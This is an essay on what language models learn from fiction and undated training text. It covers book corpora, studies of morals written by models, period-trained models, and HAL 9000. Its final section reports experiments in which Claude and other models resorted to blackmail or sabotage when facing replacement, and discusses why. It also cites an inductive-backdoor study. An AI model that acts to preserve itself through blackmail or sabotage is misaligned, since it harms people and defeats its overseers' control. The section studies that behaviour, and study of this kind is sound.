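The economist Robin Hanson thinks that fiction leaves out much of modern life. In the Overcoming Bias post *Why We Fight Over Fiction*, he argues that authors prefer situations their readers already know how to judge, and avoid worlds in which an action has serious consequences but neither author nor reader can easily tell whether it was right. A story can still be morally ambiguous. Viewers of *The Sopranos* may not know whom to root for, but they know what to think of murder and adultery.

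Hanson puts large firms, government agencies and markets in this category. Authors who write about modern life therefore tend to stick to love and family, or to wars and corrupt politicians. Others write Westerns, or films like *Star Wars* that resemble them. He allows for exceptions when the wrong is obvious, such as a company whose pollution causes cancer or a boss who harasses an employee. A commenter on the post suggests instead that old organisations may have been just as confusing, but that modern audiences don't notice when a Western oversimplifies them.

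Some novels don't fit. In Anthony Trollope's *The Warden* (1855), a gentle clergyman receives £800 a year for looking after twelve old men in an almshouse. The land that pays for it has become much more valuable since the founder's death, and a young reformer argues that the money belongs to the old men. The clergyman comes to doubt his right to the income and resigns. The old men get no more money and lose a friend. Trollope was writing about his own time, and it is hard to say who behaved well. In Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, neither Josef K. nor the reader ever learns what he is accused of.

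Hanson only claims a tendency, so a handful of novels can't refute him, but he offers no counts to support it. Someone could test his claim by sampling a few thousand novels and recording how many have plots that depend on a decision inside a large organisation. I would be surprised if many did. The test would also need a definition of "hard to judge", which would be difficult to write.

If he is right, fiction teaches models little about conduct in large organisations, but models also learn from court records, business journalism and complaints about managers. An adult who has read only romances can learn about offices by working in one, whereas a model depends on what other people have written about working there. Employees often have good reasons not to publish what they know.

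### Which books developers collect

A few of the book collections that developers have used are publicly known. Roland and So report that the journalist Alex Reisner found Meta had trained one of its Llama models on about 170,000 books, roughly a third of them fiction. The books included works by Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith, so the model's fiction was not all popular entertainment.

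BookCorpus, the collection of novels that the first GPT and BERT learned from, was much narrower. Roland and So say that it reflects the commercial fiction of the early 2010s. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) describes it slightly differently, as self-published e-books that their authors were giving away. Only 7,185 of its reported 11,038 books are unique. Romance is overrepresented, probably because it sells well among self-published books. A model trained on this collection would have learned from many stories in which a proud man turns out to be kind, and perhaps fewer in which a charming man turns out to be dishonest, like Wickham in *Pride and Prejudice*.

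A model also doesn't learn equally from every book. Researchers can estimate which books it learned most from by hiding a character's name in a passage and prompting the model to supply it. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested GPT-4 this way on several hundred works of English-language fiction. GPT-4 did well on novels from before 1923, which anyone can copy legally. Among books still in copyright, 12 of the 20 on which it did best were science fiction or fantasy, including *Harry Potter*, *Dune* and *The Hunger Games*. It did poorly on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain, and on novels that had won awards from the Black Caucus of the American Library Association.

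*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports similar differences between individual books. The extraction rate measures how much of a book's text researchers can get a model to reproduce. For Llama 3 70B, it was 6.27% for *The Da Vinci Code* and 0.10% for Andrew Sean Greer's *The Confessions of Max Tivoli*. In *Experimental Narratives* (2023), a study of stories about people who create artificial humans, GPT recognised every film and series script but only some of the literary works.

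These studies measure memorisation, which depends on how often the same words appear in the training data. A model may have learned something from Greer's novel without being able to recite it, just as most people can't quote the books that influenced them. But if fans have quoted *The Hunger Games* on thousands of websites, its view of power and rebellion probably influences the model more than that of a prize-winning novel few people discuss online.

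### Situated readers

The people who wrote all this text did so from particular positions. Donna Haraway, an American scholar of science and feminism, argued in "Situated Knowledges" (1988) that everyone sees from a body, a place and a social position. She calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere "the god trick". She also rejects relativism, the idea that all views are equally good, as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She thinks people can be objective about what they see if they acknowledge where they are looking from and take responsibility for it.

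In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, a reader who has begged for food may notice how easily the ant refuses, while one who has supported an idle brother may notice how confidently the grasshopper asks. Each sees something real that the other might miss, and neither would see more by ignoring their own experience.

Hans Robert Jauss, a German literary historian, applied a similar idea to reading. In a 1967 lecture, published in English as "Literary History as a Challenge to Literary Theory", he argued that readers approach a book with a "horizon of expectations", which they get from the genre, other books and their own lives. His best example is Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*. In 1857 a French prosecutor accused Flaubert of glorifying adultery and cited a passage in which Emma Bovary rejoices at having a lover. The passage conveys her thoughts without quotation marks or comment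 from the narrator. Readers of the time expected a narrator to tell them what to think of such a woman, so the prosecutor took her joy for Flaubert's own opinion, though the court acquitted him.

The prosecutor read the words carefully but drew the wrong lesson because of the expectations he brought to the novel. Readers who have grown up with novels like Flaubert's seldom make this mistake. Expectations differ between places and groups as well as between periods, and the differences between periods are a bigger problem when training text is undated.

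### All standpoints, an average, or none?

A language model learns from the prosecutor's speech, Flaubert's defenders and thousands of later critics. It might have all their standpoints, an average of them, or none.

The training procedure itself favors learning many standpoints over averaging them, though the model will learn the common ones better. Suppose that 60 out of every 100 texts on the ant and the grasshopper end with a moral about work, and the other 40 with one about sharing. The loss is lowest if the model gives the two morals probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which requires learning both. If a text opens with a note that a trade union published it, the model can lower the loss further by raising the probability of the moral about sharing.

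A model can learn several readings of a story from its training texts but give only one when it writes. Suppose 60% of the texts say the moral is about work and 40% disagree. If the software always picks the likelier moral, the model will write about work every time. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect if most raters prefer one kind of answer. A user who asks for the moral then gets a single reading, with no sign that the texts disagreed.

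Haraway's account gives a reason to say that a model has no standpoint. It has never begged for food or refused to feed anyone, and it won't have to live with the consequences of either moral. It can imitate a hungry reader and a generous one in the same minute, which is close to what she means by being everywhere equally. But its answers still depend on who wrote the training text and what the raters liked, and a user may find those influences harder to allow for than a critic's known politics.

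So a model can probably imitate an uneven range of standpoints but uses a narrower range by default. How narrow depends on the model, and there is now some evidence on this for story morals.

### Fourteen novels in fourteen languages

In a study presented at a conference in October 2026, Wu and Piper compared morals written by seven models with the 588 they had collected from people. The plot summaries came from Wikipedia and covered one novel from each of 14 countries, including Kobo Abe's *The Woman in the Dunes* from Japan and Robert Heinlein's *Time for the Stars* from the United States. The people who read a summary in a given language lived in the matching country. Each model wrote 196 morals, one for every story in every language.

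The researchers used software that turns each moral into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are. The table's first column of figures compares each source's morals with people's morals for the same story in the same language. The second compares each source's own morals for the same story across languages.

| Source of the morals | Similarity to people's morals | Similarity across languages |
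|---|---|---|
| People | 0.429 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.473 | 0.571 |
| GPT-4o | 0.472 | 0.677 |
| Phi3 | 0.403 | 0.587 |
| Gemma3 | 0.402 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.343 | 0.559 |
| Aya 35B | 0.340 | 0.561 |
| Aya 8B | 0.340 | 0.541 |

The morals written by Gemini and GPT-4o were closer to people's morals than people's morals were to one another. The difference was small, and it shrank further when Wu and Piper adjusted for the length of the morals. Both models' morals were also far more repetitive across languages than people's. The small models' morals were too, according to the paper's table, but according to its text, two of those models produced more varied morals than people did.

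The Dutch novel is a detective story about a murder, and "justice" appears in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals for it and in 7 of Gemini's. People's morals included "Even an old hand can make a mistake" and "Sometimes not knowing is a remedy". Phi3 wrote in eight of the languages that kindness brings unexpected rewards, which is an odd moral for a murder story. A model's morals can thus vary little either because they repeat a theme of the story or because they have little to do with the story at all.

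Wu and Piper then checked which values the morals expressed, using a list of ten that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed. GPT-4o and Gemini each labelled the morals. Both found that the models' morals expressed common values, such as security and concern for others, more often than people's did. GPT-4o found security in 45% of its own morals and 17% of people's. Gemini found it in 73% and 65% of the same morals, so the labels are useful only for rough comparisons. Both labellers found power and pleasure less often in the models' morals, but these differences rest on very few cases. By GPT-4o's count, power appears in three of its own 196 morals, two of Gemini's and about 16 of people's 588. Wu and Piper also say that the models neglect achievement, but by Gemini's count the models' morals mention it slightly more often than people's do.

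### The average reader

Wu and Piper suggest that the large models write something close to the centre of what people write. A small example shows how one moral can be closer to everybody than they are to each other. Suppose three people read the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, and one writes about work, another about sharing and the third about planning ahead. Give each moral a score for each of the three themes, so that the morals become $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The usual measure of similarity between two such lists is

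$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|},$$

which is 0 for any two of these readers. Now a model writes that people should work hard, plan ahead and share what they have, or $(1,1,1)$. Its similarity to each reader is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. It agrees with all three better than any of them agrees with another, although none of them would have written it. If the model gives the same moral in every language, its morals also have a similarity of 1 to each other. The example therefore reproduces both of Wu and Piper's main results.

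The real models were not very close to the centre, however. If readers' morals have an average similarity of $c$, the centre of a large group has an average similarity of about $\sqrt{c}$ to its members. For $c = 0.429$ that is about 0.65. Gemini and GPT-4o reached 0.47, though perhaps no single sentence could reach 0.65. The models seem to lean towards what many readers share, but calling them average readers exaggerates how well they represent everyone.

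In a second survey, people chose between pairs of morals for five of the stories. They strongly preferred a moral written for that story, and slightly preferred one by somebody from their own country. They also preferred GPT-4o's morals to other people's, whichever country the writers came from. This preference would make sense if GPT-4o, like GPT-4, often combines several themes in one moral. It also gives developers who follow their users' preferences little reason to make morals more varied.

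### How much of the variety is cultural?

The morals people drew from the stories in this study varied mostly from person to person and hardly at all by culture, so the study gives little evidence that models erase differences between cultures. Sharing a language raised the similarity of two people's morals by only about 0.01, while the typical spread of the scores was about 0.15. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.054 for this difference and a table in its appendix gives 0.005, but the effect is tiny either way.

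The human morals came from many people's separate readings of the story, whereas GPT-4o's all came from one model. A person who wrote 14 morals for the same story would probably repeat herself too. To find out whether GPT-4o treats cultures alike, the researchers would also have had to check whether several of its morals in the same language were any more similar than its morals in different languages. The study does show that a crowd of people offers more variety than a single model, which matters if millions of students ask the same model what a novel means.

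The design could also have hidden cultural differences. Each culture contributed one novel, so the effects of culture can't be separated from those of the book. Everyone read only a summary, usually in machine translation. Wu and Piper found no sign that translation made the morals people drew more or less similar, but a summary of *The Woman in the Dunes* leaves out most of what a Japanese reader might recognise and a Swedish reader might not. They also used people's language and location as a stand-in for culture, and warn against treating their results as facts about particular cultures. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were well behind the best models by the time the study appeared, and newer models may vary more or less than they did.

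### Asking for a standpoint

Wu and Piper found this lack of variety even though they had told the model whose reading to give. Their prompt told it to imagine that it was a native speaker who grew up in the country concerned. For the Egyptian novel, *Azazel*, GPT-4o wrote as an Egyptian that "the pursuit of truth and inner freedom requires courage", and as a Czech that the search for truth and personal freedom may require courage.

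The prompt may partly explain this, because it also asked for values that are "widely accepted" in the culture, an instruction the people in the study weren't given. Someone who followed it would leave out anything controversial, and widely accepted values are probably the ones cultures are most likely to share.

Wu and Piper also tried writing the whole prompt in the language of the story. The morals became longer and more specific, but less like people's. Gemini's varied less across languages than before, or more, depending on how one reads the paper's wording, and 

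GPT-4o's changed in the opposite direction. Either way, both models still varied much less than people did.

The wording of a prompt can change the moral a model draws from a story. *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs* collected model-written morals for over 9,000 plot summaries of novels, and assigned different prompts at random because the morals varied so much in meaning. It treats each moral as one possible interpretation of the novel. This variety is useful to a historian who wants many readings, but a moral that changes because someone rephrased the prompt doesn't represent anyone's standpoint.

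Prompts that ask for a more particular reader might work better. "An out-of-work musician who has just lost her flat" gives a model more detail than "a native speaker of English", and such a reader would probably have a strong opinion of the ant. The model would base her reading on what musicians have written about losing their homes and what other people have written about musicians. If much more of the text comes from other people, the model may give the reading they imagine a musician would have. Showing the result to some musicians would be the easiest way to check.

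## What is lost when training text carries no date?

Musicians can check whether a model has got a musician's point of view right, but no reader from 1850 is alive to do the same. Models learn about earlier ways of reading from the writing people left behind, and much of that writing has no reliable date in the training data.

### How a text loses its date

Suppose a novel came out in 1850. A volunteer typed it up and posted it online in 2004, and a program that collects web pages copied it in 2019. The developer mixes it with recipes and news reports to train a model. If any date survives, it is probably 2019. A sentence in the novel about a wife's duties then counts for as much in training as a 2019 blog post.

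*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes this mixing of periods as standard practice, and says the mixing makes it hard for a model to tell what was true from what is true. To train on one period at a time, Faro and colleagues sorted 100 billion tokens of web text by the date a program collected each page. They acknowledge that this is often not the date the page was written.

Library catalogues are better, but they have errors too. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to exclude everything written after 1913. For a journal, however, the catalogue may give only the year the series began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives of the United States* began in 1789, so volumes from after 1964 passed the filter, and an early version of the model could explain the Civil Rights Act. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, had a similar problem with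 a Polish digital library that files each book under the period of the original work, which let in 79 translations recent enough to still be in copyright. A new translation of an old story brings in the translator's language and perhaps some of their attitudes.

### A tale about an obedient wife

The last story in Boccaccio's *Decameron*, from about 1353, is about Griselda, a peasant's daughter who marries a marquis after promising to obey him. He takes away her daughter and later her son, and lets her believe he has had them killed. Years later he sends her home in only her shift, then calls her back to get the house ready for his new bride. Griselda never complains. The bride turns out to be her daughter, her son is alive too, and the marquis takes Griselda back.

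For centuries people used the story of Griselda to praise obedience. In the 1390s a Parisian householder put it in a book of advice for his young wife, though he thought the marquis too cruel. Most readers today would probably call the marquis's behaviour abuse.

A website might carry a retelling from an English schoolbook of 1850, in modern-looking spelling, with the moral "A good wife obeys without complaint". A reader who knows the date can infer that the author may have been giving practical advice as well as praising a virtue, because under English law at the time a husband owned his wife's earnings and a full divorce took an Act of Parliament. The reader can also infer that the moral was conventional, since few schoolbooks would print something that most parents objected to. A living author who wrote the same sentence would be joking or trying to provoke people.

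The reader can also see that most of the people who condemn the marquis came later. Without dates, she would know only that people disagree about Griselda, as they do about the ant and the grasshopper, and not that one opinion has largely replaced the other. This seems the most serious loss, because a lesson people have given up then looks the same as one they are still arguing about. Marcuzzo and colleagues relied on knowing the difference when they replaced outdated morals in MORABLES.

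Knowing the date doesn't settle what the story means, though. Boccaccio's own narrator calls the marquis's behaviour mad and brutal. Petrarch, who retold the story in Latin in 1373, thought it should teach people to be as steadfast towards God as Griselda was towards her husband. A reader would also be wrong to assume that everyone in the Middle Ages wanted wives to copy her.

### Can a model work out the date for itself?

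A model may not need a label, because old texts differ from new ones in spelling, vocabulary and subject, and training rewards a model for picking up on this. Suppose that 90% of the comments on Griselda from before 1900 praise her obedience, that 10% of those since 1950 do, and that the training text contains equal numbers of each. A model that ignores their age will give praise a probability of 0.5, which is wrong for both periods. If words like "vouchsafe" make it 80% sure that a comment is old, its best estimate is

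$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

The method fails when editors have removed the clues to a comment's date. If a fifth of the comments that look modern are really old ones in updated spelling, the model's estimate of how often modern readers praise Griselda will be $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$, more than twice the true rate of 0.1.

Even a text's original spelling can mislead about its date. Polish printers once wrote *komisya* for "commission" and later wrote *komisja*, but Kocur found that newspapers in the same city could differ widely long before the rules changed. In Lwów, *Gazeta Lwowska* used the newer kind of spelling 5% of the time and *Dziennik Polski* 98% of the time. Kocur therefore used spelling only to support other evidence that a document was too recent.

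The age of a text's language can affect how well models perform on it. Luo and colleagues tested how well models pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and had Claude rewrite the scenes in 1800s prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0% on the rewritten scenes. TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues had trained on old text, improved from 36.2% to 40.0%. A small modern model may therefore do worse on an old story than on a new one with the same plot, simply because of the prose.

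A model may also represent something like a date internally. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) describes a method for finding a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to historical period, much as Anthropic's researchers found emotion vectors in Claude. The method then uses that direction to shift the model's writing from one era towards another.

A model that has information about dates may still not use it when answering a question. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, on newspaper-archive questions that each ended with a year. Without the year, the models lost 40% to 48% of their correct answers, so they still got more than half of them right. Some of those questions had only one possible answer, but for others the models may have guessed the most familiar one. A smaller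 model, Mistral 7B, correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, then gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010. When a phrase like "5 years ago" replaced the year, the six models lost 28% to 50% of their correct answers, although all of them could do the subtraction. These models are now old, and current ones probably handle such questions better.

### Writing as if from the past

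A model that distinguishes historical periods should be able to write convincing prose in the style of one. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. A smaller model trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help.

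Kocur found that examples helped models use old Polish spelling. He told two modern models that they were continuing a 1905 newspaper in the spelling of the time, and they still used the newer spelling over 96% of the time. When he gave them four real passages in the old spelling, the rate fell to 45% for one model and 77% for the other. Spelling is easy to copy from an example, but the example may not show what people assumed in 1905.

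Fine-tuning works better than prompting. Underwood and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from the period, and the dating model could then hardly distinguish its writing from real passages. For a harder test, they chose topics that people now see differently, such as the disease beriberi, which many doctors then blamed on a fungus. Experts saw four answers to each question and had to find the one from a real book. They picked the real answer 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30%, and the two ordinary models' a combined 14%.

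Even a much smaller amount of old material can have a surprisingly broad effect. In "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model only to give outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, citing the telegraph as a recent invention. The model must already have connected the old names with their period, which is good evidence that models can learn which period a text comes from without being given its date.

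The newest test is *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which has 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question comes with a setting. For example, one asks how Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist writing in 1922, judged Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu's actual answer credits Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers comes from a British colonial report of 1882, which describes Macaulay's influence as decisive. To choose between them, a model would need Basu's standpoint as well as the date.

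The table's first column of figures shows how many years too late a trained classifier dated each model's answers. The second is a score for writing passages and dialogue that fit the setting, on a scale where real answers average 90. The third shows, out of 100, how closely the style resembles that of real passages.

| Model | Years too late | Fit with the setting | Authentic style |
|---|---|---|---|
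| GPT-4o | 79.1 | 26.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 44.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 2.9 | 53.8 | 88.4 |
| Talkie-1930, trained on text up to 1930 | 12.6 | 32.9 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 6.6 | 71.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.0 | 71.4 | 23.7 |

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is very good at matching the right decade, so the best models no longer fail at this as models did in 2025. Its writing is still pastiche, however. Underwood and colleagues say that models put "thee" and "thou" into nineteenth-century dialogue where they don't belong, and may make female characters exaggeratedly pious. A model that exaggerates in this way would probably make a Victorian Griselda meeker than the Victorians did. Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1's style far more convincing, but its score for filling gaps in period texts dropped from 65.6 to 38.9.

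Labels matter when someone asks a model a question. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong settings, its score for fit fell from 68.0 to 54.3. Reasoning models could also tell, with 71% to 84% accuracy, that their own weak answers were worse than the real ones, so they seem to know more about a period than their writing shows.

A Claude model graded how well the answers fitted their settings, and nobody has measured how well people would grade them. People aren't reliable judges of old prose. According to *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), two humanities scholars each mistook about 40% of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine-written text.

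### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving modern text out altogether. Luo and colleagues and Kocur describe several such models, including their own.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B (a family of models) | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Between 1913 and 1946 |
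| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | 1930 |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | English from 1800 onwards | 1875 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish | 1918 |

About 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books and journals in Harvard's library. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices, and built a new tokenizer so that modern words wouldn't affect how the software splits old words. Teaching the model to answer questions was harder, because developers usually use answers written by living people or modern models. Luo and colleagues instead built every answer from words in a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of words like "the" and "thou".

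They then asked the model about 1,744 historical events. On the strict scoring, which required the right year and some further detail, the best version of TypewriterLM answered 6.2% of the questions about events up to its cutoff and 0.1% of those about later events. The second figure is only partly reassuring, because a model that recalls so few earlier events would also answer few questions about later ones, even if its training text covered them. Talkie-1930 answered 34.5% of the questions about events before its cutoff, but Luo and colleagues report that it could also name the American president of 1936.

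Another check is how much later material surprises a model. Researchers can measure this in bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}.$$

As with perplexity, fewer bits per byte means the text is easier to predict. In Kocur's experiment, the largest Wieszcz model scored 0.89 bits per byte on phrases from before 1919 and 3.95 on later ones, such as "Gestapo". A modern Polish model scored 1.39 and 1.26. Each model was worse at predicting the other's vocabulary, as should happen if the Wieszcz model's older training text really doesn't contain the later words.

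Kocur had also searched his collection for signs of later text and removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of it. The name "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents before the removal and in none afterwards. But 13 documents were scans from a lending collection of modern editions, and none of their recorded dates showed this. He estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the final collection is still too recent, and says there may be more.

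These models explain things missing from their training text in terms of things it contains. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the Polish model gave the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. TimeCapsule described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that a model trained on Classical Chinese explained the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials writing about manufacturing quotas.

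Social values are harder to check than facts. Luo and colleagues say that attitudes from after 1913 could have got into their model without their tests finding them. If the model condemned the marquis in the story of Griselda, that judgment might come from a stray modern journal or from a reader of 1880 who was ahead of her time. Kocur warns that his models do reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic ones.

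A model trained on nothing written after 1913 couldn't learn that people later changed their minds about obedient wives. To learn that, it would need text from both periods and some way of telling them apart. Someone studying the change might still prefer to compare two models. Underwood and colleagues suggest training models with and without a particular group of novels to see how those books affected opinions about marriage. They think it plausible that the "New Woman" novels changed early twentieth-century attitudes, but nobody can rerun history without the novels.

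### Splitting training by date

Faro and colleagues tried to keep several periods in one system. They trained six small models, each on the web pages that programs had collected in one two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about a given year, their system, TiMoE, ignores every model whose period is later and combines the predictions of the rest:

$$P(\text{next token}) = \sum_{k \le t} w_k\, P_k(\text{next token}).$$

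Here $P_k$ is the period-$k$ model's prediction, $t$ is the period of the question, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. A question about 2018 therefore uses the models for 2013–14, 2015–16 and 2017–18.

This cut mistakes that relied on later knowledge by up to 15%. On questions whose answers change with the year, the system scored about three percentage points higher than ordinary models with six times as many parameters as each of its parts. It did worse on general tests, averaging 49.6% compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on everything. The paper reports this as a 5.6% loss relative to the single model's score. Some of the loss probably has little to do with dates, because the single model learned from all 100 billion tokens, while each of the system's six parts learned from at most a quarter of them.

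TiMoE wouldn't help with Griselda, because it dates a page by when a program collected it. A schoolbook from 1850 that someone posted in 2015 would be grouped with pages from 2015 or later. The system can keep a model from using later text, but it can't mark old text as old. Faro and colleagues mention a simpler method, which is to put a date in front of each piece of training text. A model could then learn separately what people said about wives in 1850 and in 2015, provided the dates were right.

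### Reading in order and reading again

People don't read in historical order either. A reader may read *Pride and Prejudice* at fifteen and the story of Griselda, which is more than four centuries older, at forty. But she reads each at a particular point in her life, and she can reread it later. At fifteen she may find Mrs Bennet merely silly for trying to marry off her daughters. When she rereads the novel with daughters of her own, she may notice that Mrs Bennet understands the entail better than Mr Bennet does.

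Pretraining software usually shuffles the text, so a model may see the end of a debate before the beginning. Order can matter a great deal. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it quickly lost the first skill. Mixing the examples helps prevent this forgetting. Faro and colleagues also guarded against it by keeping the older models frozen, so that new text can't overwrite what they learned.

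Starting with easy material has had mixed results. In "Curriculum Learning" (2009), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues found that a network recognised shapes better if it began with simple ones, and that a language model did better if its vocabulary grew in stages. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, teams trained models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, and many tried ordering the text to help the models learn. The organisers reported that this mostly didn't work. The end of training may matter more. Meta found in 2024 that finishing with high-quality text considerably improved a small Llama 3 model's mathematics but made almost no difference to the largest model's.

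For a language model, the closest thing to rereading is a second pass through the same text. Kocur's models went through their collection twice, and the second pass lowered their loss on unfamiliar text by about 0.09 to 0.12, in the units of the pretraining loss formula. About half of that drop came at the end of the run, when training makes smaller and smaller adjustments. Moving up one model size lowered the loss about twice as much as the whole second pass. The largest model also had the biggest gap between text it had seen and text it hadn't, which suggests that some of its gain from rereading was memorisation.

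These experiments measure skill or prediction, so a better score doesn't show that a model has changed how it judges a character such as Mrs Bennet. To study how order affects lessons, a researcher could train two small models on the same dated collection of comments on Griselda, one in the order they were written and the other in shuffled order. The objections to the marquis would come last in the first model's training, and it would probably repeat them more often than the second. It might do so only because they came last, so the researcher should also train a third model on the comments in reverse order.

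## What do models take from fiction when they are trained on it?

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, learns by reading two astronauts' lips that they may disconnect it. It kills one of them and locks the other out of the ship. Most viewers take this as a warning to people who build machines. They might conclude that a computer shouldn't control a ship unless people can switch it off, or that giving a computer secret orders that conflict with its other duties is dangerous.

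A language model learns from a written version of *2001* by predicting its text. When HAL discovers the astronauts' plan, the loss falls if the model expects HAL to resist, and the loss formula doesn't mark resistance as something to avoid. The model also learns from reviews and essays that spell out the warning, so it can probably state the story's lesson very well. But if the model is managing a company's email and discovers a plan to replace it, its situation is much more like HAL's than a reviewer's.

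Children can make a similar mistake, as Rousseau feared they would with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The moral of the wolf and the crane is meant for people in the crane's position, but a reader who identified with the wolf could learn to get help by promising a reward and then withholding it.

### Stories as a source of values

The idea of using stories to improve a machine's conduct is older than today's assistants. In the 2016 paper "Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents", Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that stories contain much unstated knowledge about how people should behave, which nobody could write out as a list of rules. In their main example, a robot has to fetch a prescription, and the quickest way is to take the medicine and leave without paying.

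The Quixote system started from simple stories that many people had written about visiting a pharmacy. Software combined these into a map of the usual events and their order. A robot then practised in a simulation and earned a reward for each step that followed the map, such as waiting in line or paying.

Quixote avoided the problem with HAL because Riedl and Harrison had decided in advance whose conduct it should copy. The stories were about ordinary customers, and they rewarded the robot for acting like one. In pretraining, nobody picks a character for the language model to copy, and it has to predict the customer, the thief and the pharmacist equally well.

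### A model with novels and a model without

Roland and So tried to isolate what novels contribute to a model. They trained two versions of BERT, which fills in hidden words, on 2 billion words each. One version's training text was all Wikipedia, while the other's included 500 million words of self-published novels and 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. They then tested how well each version predicted hidden words in passages outside both training sets. The perplexities in the table are calculated from the losses they report, and a lower perplexity means better predictions.

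| Test | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses in Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| Correct guesses in novels | 54% | 66% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Perplexity on novels | 10.8 | 5.3 |

Each model did better on the kind of text it had seen more of, but the model whose training included novels also did better on about two dozen words in Wikipedia articles. These included pronouns such as "you", "she" and "them", and the verbs "could", "would", "know" and "want". It did worse on proper names, including "Michelle" and "Ronnie". To fill in "she", a model has to keep track of who a passage is about, so novels may give it practice in following a person through a text.

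A few of the gains, such as those on "scorer" and the euro sign, have no obvious connection with fiction. Roland and So's statistical test accounts for chance in the choice of passages, but they compared only one model of each kind, so some of the differences may come from chance variation in training.

They also ranked passages from unseen novels by how much training on novels had helped, and looked at the top passage from each of fifty authors. Every passage had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point in the plot. In one, from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and takes it as a sign that he wants to argue. A model can predict such a passage better if it has learned that people read each other's faces, which is close to the skill that Kidd and Castano tried to measure in human readers.

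BERT dates from 2018, is far smaller than current models, and can't hold a conversation. Roland and So tested how well it predicted words, not how it judged or treated anyone. Their experiment supports the view that novels teach a model how characters perceive and want things, but it can't show whether a model takes a lesson from what happens to those characters.

### Did Claude learn to blackmail from science fiction?

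In a 2025 experiment, Lynch and colleagues put models in HAL's position. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs in one version of the experiment, and four models from other companies did so in 79% to 96%.

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations for this conduct in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Anthropic's training might have rewarded this kind of conduct by accident, the conduct might have spread from training meant to improve other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the third is largely right. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, while in the blackmail test the model acts on its own and uses email. In their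 view, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go, with expectations about AIs that it most likely learned from science fiction.

Part of their evidence is a related test in which an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct partly to a character called Claude, so under another name the model acted more like the AIs described in its training data.

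Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on 14 million tokens of new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to think and behave, and then gave it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved less than a model that hadn't been trained on the stories, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or anything else in the tests. The researchers also found that conduct improved during later reinforcement learning, which counts against their first two explanations.

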